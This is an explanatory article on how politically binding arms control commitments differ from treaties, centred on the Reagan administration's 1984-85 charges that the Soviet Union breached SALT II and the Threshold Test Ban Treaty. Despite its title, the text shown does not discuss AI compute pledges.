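# Breaches of politically binding arms control commitments: SALT II, Helsinki, the Vienna Document and AI compute pledges

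## What is a politically binding commitment?

In January 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States had signed in 1979 and then declined to ratify. Both governments had said they would not undercut the treaty as long as the other did the same, and the US accusation rested largely on that promise.

A politically binding commitment, also called a political commitment, is a promise that the states making it expect each other to keep, but that creates no obligation under international law. Legal obligations come from treaties in force or from customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as law. A state can breach either kind of commitment by not doing what it said it would do, but only the breach of a legal obligation makes it legally responsible.

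### How a text becomes a treaty

Most of the rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which entered into force in 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). A text's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. An exchange of letters can be one, and a solemn declaration signed by presidents may not be. The definition does not use the word "intent", but lawyers read it into the phrase "governed by international law", so a text is a treaty if the states that made it meant international law to govern it.

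A major arms control treaty normally goes through three steps: signature, ratification and entry into force. Signature usually does no more than fix the text and show that the government is interested. By ratifying, a state formally tells the other side that it consents to be bound. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after two-thirds of the senators present approve it, although people often say that the Senate ratifies it. The treaty starts to bind when it enters into force, on a date normally set by its own terms, often the day the two sides exchange their ratifications. Only then is a state a "party" in the Vienna Convention's sense.

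Years can pass between a treaty's signature and its entry into force. START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 but did not enter into force until late 1994, and its successor START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

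Some treaties do not require ratification. Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree that signature alone will bind them, and under Article 7 a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no special authority to sign. So a foreign minister can, in principle, bind a country by signing a document at the end of a meeting. One of the cases below concerned whether a minister had done this.

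### The forms a political commitment takes

Some politically binding commitments are treaties that never entered into force but that states choose to observe, such as SALT II. A more common form is the joint declaration, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for security in Europe and promised, among other things, to give notice of large military manoeuvres.

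Governments can also make parallel statements without any shared text. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, and neither leader signed anything. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement that seven governments set up in 1987, each member applies the same guidelines to exports of missiles and missile parts, especially missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The guidelines are not part of a treaty, but each government enforces them through its own licensing law, which binds exporters.

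The Congressional Research Service classifies American practice in much the same way. It separates formal treaties from both informal arrangements that the United States has agreed to observe and restraints that it has adopted alone or in parallel with another country.

These forms differ greatly in how much text there is to hold a state to. SALT II had the definitions, counting rules and agreed statements of a full treaty because its negotiators expected it to become one, while the 1991 announcements were speeches. A political commitment can be as precise as any law, and more precise than a vaguely worded legal obligation, though people often assume that "non-binding" means "vague".

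### Telling the two apart

Drafters rely mostly on word choice to signal whether they intend a text to be legally binding. In treaties, "parties" "agree" that they "shall" do something once the text "enters into force". In political texts, "participants" "intend" to do something, or "will" do it, from the day the text "comes into effect". Under the Helsinki Final Act, a political text, signatories "will" notify one another of their manoeuvres.

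A clause on a text's legal status is better evidence of whether the text is legally binding than any verb in it. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, and a state that has not registered a treaty cannot invoke it before a UN body. Negotiators who want to avoid a legally binding agreement can therefore write that their text is not eligible for registration, as they did at Helsinki. Today they more often write that the text is not legally binding.

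When a text does not specify whether it is legally binding, lawyers look at who negotiated it, whether a government sent it to parliament, whether anyone registered it and how the states behaved afterwards. This is difficult because governments use the same terms to mean different things. British officials, for instance, generally keep the title "memorandum of understanding" for texts they regard as non-binding. Yet in 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty. It had a clause on entry into force, and Kenya had registered it.

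### Two cases that moved the line

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France before the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but during 1974 its president, foreign minister and defence minister each said publicly that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. In the Nuclear Tests judgments of December 1974, the judges held by nine votes to six that these statements had legally bound France. They reasoned that a public declaration creates an obligation if the state making it intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts it or offers anything in return. Since France now had a legal duty to stop, the Court had nothing left to decide.

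No French official had said that the statements were legally binding, and many lawyers have doubted that France intended them to be. Treating them as binding also gave the Court a convenient way out of a case in which the defendant had not appeared. In 1986 a chamber of the same Court read the precedent narrowly in a frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. It refused to treat a remark by Mali's head of state to a press agency as binding, partly because nothing had stopped the two countries from making a formal agreement. If that reasoning is right, most parallel arms control statements are clearly political rather than legal commitments. Washington and Moscow knew how to write a treaty in 1991, having signed START I that July, but they chose to make their commitments in speeches instead.

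Qatar and Bahrain disputed islands, shoals and a sea boundary. At Doha in December 1990, their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed a document headed "Minutes". It recorded, among other things, that the two sides could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if Saudi mediation had not settled it by the following May. Qatar went to the Court in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had meant to sign only a political understanding, and that his country's constitution would not have let him conclude such a treaty on the spot.

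In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice found by 15 votes to 1 that the Minutes, together with earlier exchanges of letters with the Saudi king, were international agreements "creating rights and obligations for the Parties". The Court relied on the content of the Minutes, which listed commitments the governments had accepted and did not merely summarise a discussion. It held that a minister who had signed such a text could not say afterwards that he had intended something less than a binding agreement. Qatar's delay of about six months in registering the document did not change the finding.

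The judgment shows that an informal document can still be legally binding. The court inferred intention from the text and its context, and gave no weight to what the minister privately had in mind. Bahrain would probably not have been bound if the text had included a sentence disclaiming legal effect.

In May 2025, by contrast, the Court held that the "Bata Convention", a 1974 document that Gabon said had settled its border with Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law, despite its formal title. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, notes that the question of whether a document is legally binding also arose in an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership, which led to an award in 2026.

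### The International Law Commission's attempt at guidance

Santalova was assisting the Russian member of the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law. The Commission took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023. The special rapporteur on the topic, the French lawyer Mathias Forteau, prepared six draft conclusions for the 2025 session, but the UN's funding crisis shortened that session and the members held only a preliminary exchange in a working group.

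In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on 5 June as chair of the International Law Commission's drafting committee. According to Santalova, the Commission has provisionally adopted them. They describe practice and are not meant as rules. They define a non-legally binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' common intention, assessed case by case. If the participants have not stated their intention, it has to be inferred from a set of indicators weighed together, but the Commission has not yet listed them.

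The liveliest argument was over express disclaimers. Forteau had proposed that a statement by all the parties that their agreement is not binding should be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The committee changed this to "normally sufficient". As Fife explained, other provisions might contradict the disclaimer (a clause on settling disputes is the usual example), and some members feared letting governments write what looks like a treaty and then deny that it is one. Other members unsuccessfully sought a presumption that an agreement with a disclaimer has no legal force.

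Texts that mix binding and non-binding provisions remain hard to classify. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct against piracy that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Forteau generally holds that one binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but he has promised to address such exceptions in the commentary.

The project will help with arms control texts like the Helsinki Final Act, but it does not obviously cover paired speeches like those of 1991, since there was no written agreement between the two sides. The nearest guidance for such speeches is the Commission's 2006 principles on unilateral declarations, which build on Nuclear Tests and require clear and specific terms before a declaration binds. Forteau's proposals on the indicators are due in 2027, and the Commission has barely started on the possible legal effects of non-binding agreements.

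### Why states choose the political form

The standard account, "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?" (1991) by the political scientist Charles Lipson, gives four reasons: governments want to act quickly, avoid ratification, be able to change or drop the arrangement later, and avoid a formal, visible pledge. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 fits nearly all of them. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached it in days, mostly by letter, and the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey was made in a private conversation on condition that Moscow keep it secret, which would have been impossible with a treaty.

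An American president can make many legally binding agreements without the Senate's approval. These are called "executive agreements" in the United States, but they are treaties under international law. However, a statute dating from 1961 bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces in a militarily significant way unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. A president who lacks the votes for either can only make a political commitment, which was roughly the position with SALT II.

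Lipson also stressed that informal promises are less reassuring to the other side because they are easier to leave. States sometimes insist on a treaty for that reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush first intended to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty, and he put the cuts into one in 2002 only because Russia insisted.

In "Form and Substance in International Agreements" (2005), the law professor Kal Raustiala separates three features of an agreement that are often confused: whether it is legally binding, how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and how it provides for monitoring them. States can trade one against another. They may accept a binding treaty only after removing its demanding terms, or accept a demanding promise because it is not legally binding. Legal form alone is therefore a poor guide to how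 much an agreement restrains states.

A speaker at a Council of Europe workshop suggested that if lawyers formalise non-binding agreements too much, governments may switch to even looser arrangements.

### What the United States must tell Congress

American officials now find it harder to keep non-binding commitments secret. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. Since September 2023, an amended version has also covered "qualifying" non-binding instruments, roughly those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The department must report each one after it is concluded and again when it becomes operative. It must then publish the text within 120 days of the instrument becoming operative, unless an exemption applies, for instance because the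 text is classified. *International Commitments* (June 2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gives as an example the diplomatic notes of March 2025 under which El Salvador accepted people transferred from the United States in return for funding and support in kind.

The GAO examined the 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department had reported 90 of them late, including 25 percent of the political instruments and 30 percent of the binding agreements. The GAO estimated that 78 percent of the political instruments that had to be published online appeared there within 120 days, compared with 38 percent of the binding agreements.

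The department did worse at explaining its authority to make these promises. The law requires a detailed description of the legal basis for each instrument, but the department covered the non-binding ones with one general paragraph on the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy. It never asked the agencies for anything more specific. The GAO made seven recommendations, and the department accepted five.

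The 25 percent in the late-reporting figures is a share of the instruments that reached Congress, and nobody outside the agencies can say how many did not. An agency can conclude a non-binding instrument without clearance from the State Department, and it makes the first judgment on whether the instrument is significant enough to report. The department does not ask agencies to confirm that they have nothing to send, and as of May 2026 it had not set up the channel that the law requires for its own staff to report omissions.

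## How could a treaty that was never ratified be broken?

President Reagan sent Congress his report on Soviet noncompliance on 23 January 1984. Congress had asked for a report on agreements "to which the Soviet Union is a Party". But five of the report's seven issues arose under agreements that had no parties in the Vienna Convention's sense. Three concerned SALT II, one concerned the Helsinki Final Act, and one concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests and which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified.

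The administration therefore had to explain what kind of obligation the Soviet Union had under each agreement, and it did so in a public fact sheet, which the Reagan Library (1984) publishes with the president's message. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were in force, so Soviet breaches of them violated legal obligations. A breach of the Helsinki Final Act violated a political commitment. The kind of obligation the Soviet Union had under SALT II depended on the date.

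Reagan was less careful in his covering message. He mentioned legal obligations and political commitments once, then listed SALT II and the Helsinki Final Act alongside the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that the Soviet Union "is violating".

### The dividing line of 1981

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Their signatures obliged both countries not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty, set out in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lasts until a signatory makes clear that it will not join.

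The administration's fact sheet used the phrase from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention but prudently cited only "international law". The Convention had not entered into force when the leaders signed SALT II, the United States has never ratified it, and the Soviet Union joined it only in 1986, so the duty could bind the two countries only as customary law.

On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate on SALT II. The White House (1980) announced at the same time that he still thought ratification was in the national interest. The duty continued because Carter had asked for a delay rather than refused to ratify.

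The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union's legal obligation under SALT II ended in 1981, when the United States made clear that it did not intend to ratify the treaty, and that the Soviet Union then had only a political commitment to observe it. The administration's fact sheet gave no day and named no statement. On 16 February 1981, the month after Reagan took office, the Soviet news agency TASS complained that the new administration found the treaty unacceptable and did not intend to seek ratification. The article is in the Reagan Library's White House file *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*.

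As a result, the administration found that Soviet encryption of missile telemetry had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards, even though the practice itself may not have changed. Telemetry is the radio data a missile transmits about its own performance during a test flight, which the other side can intercept. SALT II let each country encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification by national technical means, meaning the other side's own satellites, radars and listening posts.

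| Issue in the 1984 report | Conduct before 1981 | Conduct after 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of missile telemetry | Violation of a legal obligation | Violation of a political commitment |
| Possible deployment of the SS-16 missile | Probable violation of a legal obligation | Probable violation of a political commitment |
| SS-X-25 missile as a forbidden second new type | Not yet tested | Probable violation of a political commitment |
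| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation of a legal obligation | Likely violation of a legal obligation |

The legal half of the encryption finding is the weaker half. Article 18 requires a signatory only to avoid defeating a treaty's object and purpose, not to obey every provision. The administration could have argued that encryption defeated the purpose of SALT II, because the treaty relied entirely on national technical means for verification, and without telemetry the United States could not easily check a missile's throw-weight (the payload it can carry). However, the treaty's main limits were on numbers of launchers and bombers, which satellites could count. In the fact sheet, the administration described the encryption rule and then stated its finding, without arguing the point either way.

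The dates are also a problem for the legal charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (Pike and Rich, 1984) reported that Soviet encryption had become a problem about two years after the signing, and that the Soviets had reportedly been encrypting significant portions of their telemetry since 1981. Two heavily encrypted tests had alarmed Washington in July and December 1978, but the treaty had not yet been signed, so it imposed no duty. Unless the classified evidence was much fuller, there was little conduct between June 1979 and early 1981 to support the legal charge.

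An American refusal to ratify may also not have released the Soviet Union. Under Article 18, a signatory frees itself by announcing that it will not join, and the Soviet Union never did so. A history of SALT II published by the Federation of American Scientists likewise describes each country as bound until it made its own intentions clear. On a literal reading, the United States could have kept accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a legal duty after 1981.

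The administration did not try this, and I suspect that few lawyers would have followed it.

A treaty between two countries cannot enter into force once one of them has rejected it, so by 1981 the duty no longer served a purpose. The administration therefore made the lesser charge for most of the conduct it complained about.

### Where the political commitment came from

No joint document created the commitment. It grew out of statements that leaders made separately over two years.

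The first pledge came while the legal duty still applied. On 9 May 1980, Carter said in *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania Address Before the World Affairs Council of Philadelphia* that the United States would keep to SALT II for as long as Moscow also complied, "as observed by us". That phrase left Washington to judge whether Moscow was complying. Carter also promised to seek ratification at the earliest opportune time. Brezhnev made a similar statement about Soviet intentions that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

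Reagan had attacked SALT II during the 1980 campaign, and for some months his administration had no settled policy on it. On 17 February 1981 Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, warned that officials were sending conflicting signals and asked for an interim policy. In March the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, proposed postponing a session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body that dealt with compliance under the SALT agreements. He wanted time to review whether to keep observing the 1972 agreements.

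Two of Lord's colleagues opposed the delay. They wrote in a memorandum in the Reagan Library's file that the Soviets might use the March session to pledge adherence to SALT II "as long as we do". This suggests the two colleagues did not regard Brezhnev's 1980 statement as a standing promise.

In a Memorial Day speech at Arlington National Cemetery on 31 May 1982, Reagan said the United States would "refrain from actions which undercut" existing strategic arms agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This policy became known as interim restraint. The Soviet Union again agreed to abide by SALT II.

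American officials later disagreed about when the policy had begun. The administration's 1984 fact sheet dated the US commitment from 1981, and so did *US Interim Restraint Policy*, a secret memorandum by Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, from the spring of 1985. But when Reagan announced the end of interim restraint on 27 May 1986, he said he had adopted the policy in 1982, on the eve of new arms talks (Reagan Library 1986). A draft presidential statement in the Reagan Library gives the same year.

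Both dates may be right, if the United States observed the limits for a year before Reagan said so. The difference still matters for the charge against Moscow. If the American promise dates from May 1982, the Reagan administration had spent more than a year with neither a legal duty under SALT II nor a declared policy of observing it. Soviet conduct in those months could breach only the promise Brezhnev made in 1980, when Carter, who had since left office, made a parallel one.

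### What the promise covered

The fact sheet's standard for compliance changes within three sentences. The administration wrote that the United States had committed itself not to "undercut" SALT II and that the Soviets had said they would "abide by" its provisions. It concluded that Soviet actions "contrary to" SALT II were violations of a political commitment. It did not quote the Soviet assurance or give its date.

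These phrases can mean different things. McFarlane wrote that abiding by an agreement means observing all of it, whereas a policy of not undercutting it might allow reversible departures from full compliance. He listed the legal interpretation of "no undercut" among the questions to be addressed, and told the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to review it. More than a year earlier, the administration had publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking its side of the arrangement.

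On the looser reading, the encryption finding is doubtful because the Soviets could have stopped encrypting at the next test, whereas deploying a new missile is much harder to reverse. The best defence of the finding is that it concerned the Soviet promise, which, according to the Americans, was to abide by the treaty. But the two governments had no shared text of their promises, so the Soviet government could always reply that it had promised no more than the Americans had.

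The White House used its terms inconsistently. In December 1985 the president's spokesman, Larry Speakes, said that the United States would "live under the agreements of SALT II and not violate them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Five months later Reagan said that he had dismantled a missile submarine in 1985 "not to comply with or abide by" the treaty, but to give the Soviet Union another chance to show restraint.

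Some provisions were easy to observe without a treaty in force. A country could, for example, limit itself to testing one new type of long-range missile. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its copy of the text that Carter and Brezhnev also signed the Agreed Statements and Common Understandings, which contained many of the detailed rules, including the one on encryption.

Other provisions depended on dates or on entry into force. The treaty's overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers was to apply once the treaty entered into force, and to fall to 2,250 at the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 at the signing, so full observance would have required it to dismantle about 250. The leaders' public statements did not make clear whether a promise not to undercut the treaty required those cuts or only forbade the Soviet Union from adding to its total.

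The ban on the SS-16, a Soviet missile that shared components with a shorter-range one, applied "during the term of the Treaty". Strictly, a treaty that never enters into force has no term, but the administration evidently meant the period through 1985 when the treaty would have been in force. A separate protocol, which banned deploying longer-range cruise missiles on land or at sea and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, was due to expire at the end of 1981. Washington had good reason to let it lapse, because it planned to station such cruise missiles in Europe.

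The political commitment to SALT II outlasted the treaty's term, which ended on 31 December 1985. Speakes announced that the policy would continue past that date, and it did until Reagan changed it. The commitment was therefore not simply the treaty without its legal force.

### The treaty that neither side had refused

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Starting on 31 March 1976, it prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A Senate committee reported favourably on it in 1978, but Carter halted ratification. He was concentrating on SALT II and a complete test ban, and some senators were threatening to add verification requirements. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to seek ratification until the Soviet Union accepted stricter verification.

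The administration never said it would not ratify the treaty, but its position was unclear even to its own diplomats. In June 1981 the American embassy in Moscow asked Washington whether it still considered the treaty before the Senate.

In 1984 the administration reasoned that the object-and-purpose duty still bound both countries because neither had indicated that it would refuse to ratify. It therefore found a "likely violation of legal obligations". It could instead have called the tests a breach of a political commitment, as it did with SALT II, because both governments had also said separately that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit.

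The two unratified treaties were thus treated differently because of what American officials had said about them. If Reagan had openly rejected the test ban treaty, the same Soviet explosions would have been at most political breaches. This gives governments a bad incentive, because one that leaves a treaty unratified for ten years can still hold the other side to a legal duty, but loses that ability if it admits that it does not intend to ratify.

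According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's main purpose was to stop tests in the megaton range, meaning a thousand kilotons or more. Here too, a state could break the limit without obviously defeating the treaty's purpose, for example with a 200-kiloton test.

It was also unclear whether the Soviets had broken the limit. The United States estimated yields from seismic waves, using a formula based on its own tests in Nevada. The rock in Nevada absorbs more of the waves that travel through the earth's interior than the rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a stronger signal than an American bomb of the same yield, so the formula overestimated Soviet yields.

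The first estimates were as high as 400 kilotons. American officials introduced a 20 percent correction in 1977-78 and reportedly raised it later to 30 percent, while several scientists thought it should be 35 to 45 percent. Using the 30 percent correction, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency estimated that nine Soviet tests between 1976 and 1981 had exceeded the limit, including two of between 200 and 250 kilotons and one of just over 300. The seismologists Lynn Sykes, who had helped negotiate the treaty, and Jack Evernden relied more on surface waves, which local geology affects less. They concluded that no Soviet weapon test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

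Even the higher estimates did not prove nine violations. Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The Federation thought this allowance could excuse all but three of the nine. The administration mentioned the allowance in the fact sheet and admitted it could not reach a definitive conclusion, but it did not say how many tests it thought had exceeded the limit, or by how much.

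The evidence for the finding weakened over the next few years. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the estimated Soviet yields were consistent with compliance. That year American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. From then on the 150-kiloton limit bound both countries as treaty law, so they no longer had to rely on Article 18.

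### Could a country that refused to ratify complain?

In March 1984, the Federation objected that the United States had itself kept SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty from entering into force. It said it was "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating treaties that one has refused to ratify. It also thought the accusations were dangerous, because the Soviet Union was better placed to expand its forces quickly if the limits collapsed.

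TASS had gone further in 1981, accusing the United States of violating its obligations by declining to ratify SALT II. The accusation was legally wrong, because signing a treaty does not oblige a government to ratify it. But the Soviet Union did have a political grievance, because it had spent seven years negotiating a treaty that a new president then discarded.

The SALT II charge did not depend on ratification, which answers the Federation's objection. Each government had said it would observe restraint if the other did, and each could reasonably expect the other to keep its word. By early 1985 both countries had also dismantled weapons to stay within the arrangement, although McFarlane admitted that the American ones were mostly old and that the policy had been "fairly painless". A country that is keeping its side of such a bargain can complain if the other does not. The Federation more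 or less accepted this, since it thought the United States was probably justified in claiming that Soviet encryption broke the rule.

The objection has more force against the test ban finding, because Washington based that finding on a legal duty rather than an exchange of promises. If the United States had refused to ratify, as the Federation put it, the duty had lapsed and the administration had used the wrong label. The administration could reply that it was seeking better verification, as a government does when it still hopes to ratify.

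Refusing to ratify also made the accusations harder to prove. Under the test ban treaty's protocol, each country was to supply geological data on its test sites and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its estimates. This information was missing from the dispute over yields. When the administration proposed stricter verification in 1983, the Soviet embassy replied that such questions could be settled once the treaty was ratified.

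The administration could already raise SALT II disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it reportedly hesitated for months before raising encryption there because it feared lending legitimacy to a treaty it had rejected. The two sides did not discuss the issue seriously in the commission until late 1983, shortly before Reagan sent Congress his finding.

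## What did the Soviet Union do under SALT II, and how strong was the evidence?

In January 1984 the Reagan administration made three SALT II charges against the Soviet Union, concerning two missiles, the SS-25 and the SS-16, and the encryption of telemetry. Over the next two years it added charges about the total number of Soviet launchers and bombers, the Backfire bomber, and the concealment of launchers during tests. It also became more certain of its main charge about the SS-25, but no more certain about the SS-16.

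Reagan gave the later findings to Congress in public reports and set them out in two secret directives, which the government has since declassified with some passages blacked out. Both directives are titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985). The first is dated 6 February and the second 20 December.

| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
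| SS-25 as a second new type | Probable violation | Violation | Violation, by testing and deployment |
| SS-25's light warhead | Violation, if the missile is not a new type | Same | Same |
| Encryption of telemetry | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Total launchers and bombers | Not raised | Raised in secret; conclusion blacked out | Violation |
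| Hiding which launcher fired a missile | Not raised | Not raised | Violation |
| Backfire bombers at Arctic bases | Not raised | "Inconsistent" with a commitment | "Inconsistent" with a commitment |

The administration did not define these grades in the 1984 fact sheet or in either directive, and it gave no percentages. In 1984 it used "violation", "almost certainly", "probable" and "likely". In 1985 it added weaker phrases, such as "potential violation" and "ambiguous situation". The same word could describe evidence of different strengths. In 1984 the administration called both missile charges probable, but it added a caveat only to the SS-16 charge, saying it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

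US officials graded each charge mostly by how confident they were in the facts, and gave little weight to how clear the rule was. They called encryption a "violation" without qualification from the start, although officials admitted that applying the rule required judgment. The charge that the SS-25 was a new missile rested on a numerical limit, but they at first called it only a "probable" violation.

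### The SS-25 and the 5 percent rule

Article IV of SALT II (formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) let each country test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile was new if it differed from the types tested before May 1979 in its number of stages or kind of fuel (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. The treaty defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the warheads in their casings, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

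The negotiators settled on 5 percent partly because neither country could easily detect a smaller change from a distance. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that the United States had wanted, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested the SS-25, a single-warhead missile that could travel on a truck. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said it was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three stages and solid fuel, so the dispute was over their size and weight, especially throw-weight.

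SALT II allowed a modernised SS-13 to have a throw-weight up to 5 percent greater than the original's. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's.

That margin is wide, but both throw-weight figures are estimates. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said in June 1986 that the Americans had set the SS-13's figure too low and the SS-25's too high. If only the SS-13 figure was wrong, the true value would have to be about 143 for the SS-25 to comply. If both were wrong, smaller errors would be enough. For example, an SS-13 with a true throw-weight of 120 would permit an SS-25 of 126, which would make the American estimate of 150 for the SS-25 19 percent too high.

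The SS-13 figure could have been wrong by that much. The Soviet Union first tested the missile in 1965, when American surveillance was cruder, and deployed only 60. John Pike and Jonathan Rich wrote in their critique for the Federation of American Scientists that the United States never obtained complete data on the missile's launch-weight or throw-weight.

In 1979 the two governments exchanged figures for launchers and bombers but not for the weights of existing missiles. The treaty set reference values for the one new type it permitted by that missile's twenty-fifth launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first. It had no such procedure for a missile from the 1960s.

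Data on the SS-25 were also limited. By early 1984 the Soviets had tested it only four or five times, with much of the telemetry encrypted, and American surveillance ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action for at least one test. Reagan had said in March 1983 that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. Pike and Rich thought that even "probable" was too strong unless the administration could show a difference of more than 5 percent. They accepted that the Soviets had broken the spirit of the rule, and suspected them of planning the loophole. Once the two sides had agreed on 5 percent, the Soviet delegation had suddenly proposed that the limit apply only to increases, which would have let the Soviet Union build smaller missiles freely.

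The administration raised the finding to a violation in February 1985. Reagan announced the change in his message to Congress without giving any measurements (White House, 1985). The secret directive cited "convincing evidence" from two years of SS-25 tests. More SS-25 tests would improve the estimate for that missile but not the one for the SS-13, which was the weaker of the two.

In October 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25. He called it an "unquestionable violation" of their assurances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. The next day a Soviet spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, said there had been no deployment that could be considered a breach. He did not deny that some deployment had taken place, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* noted.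 In December the administration counted the SS-25's deployment as a further violation.

Later Soviet data support the American finding. In the figures exchanged for START I in 1991, the Soviet Union gave a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25. By these figures, the SS-25's throw-weight was 167 percent of the SS-13's, while the rule allowed 105 percent. START I did not define throw-weight exactly as SALT II did, but the difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The administration was probably right about the SS-25, though it could not prove it in 1984.

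It is unclear whether the breach did much harm. Many American officials and analysts, including the Reagan-appointed Scowcroft Commission, wanted both countries to move towards single-warhead mobile missiles, because these are harder to destroy and less suited to a first strike. The United States was also developing a second new type, the Midgetman, alongside its declared one, the MX. Officials said this was not a breach because the Midgetman was far from its first flight test.

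### The weight of a single warhead

A separate rule set a minimum weight for the reentry vehicle, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. On an existing type of missile with one warhead and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. A much lighter one would let a country add warheads quickly.

SALT II required the SS-25's reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight, or at least 75 if the throw-weight was 150. Early American estimates put the reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight, or 60 to 75. Pike and Rich doubted that this left room for even one more warhead.

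Senators who described themselves as loyal Reagan supporters saw a greater danger. In September 1985 they sent him the *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985), which listed 32 Soviet violations, 11 of them under SALT II. They said that the SS-25 could carry three warheads. Three reentry vehicles that each weighed 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight would together exceed that throw-weight, so the claim could be true only if the Soviets used much lighter ones.

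The administration based its 1984 finding on the one test for which it had data. The Soviets replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half the throw-weight, and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package instead. The Americans could not check this because there had been only four or five tests.

The charge also conflicted with the other charge about the same missile, because the 50 percent rule covered only existing types. If the SS-25 was a new type, the rule did not apply to it, and if it was a modernised SS-13, it did not break the limit on new types. In its fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library, the administration recognised this and wrote that the light warhead would be a violation "even if" one accepted the Soviet argument that the missile was not a new type. Reagan dropped that condition in his covering message to Congress in February 1985, which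 said that the Soviet Union had violated both rules. It could not have done so with one missile. The senators also counted both violations.

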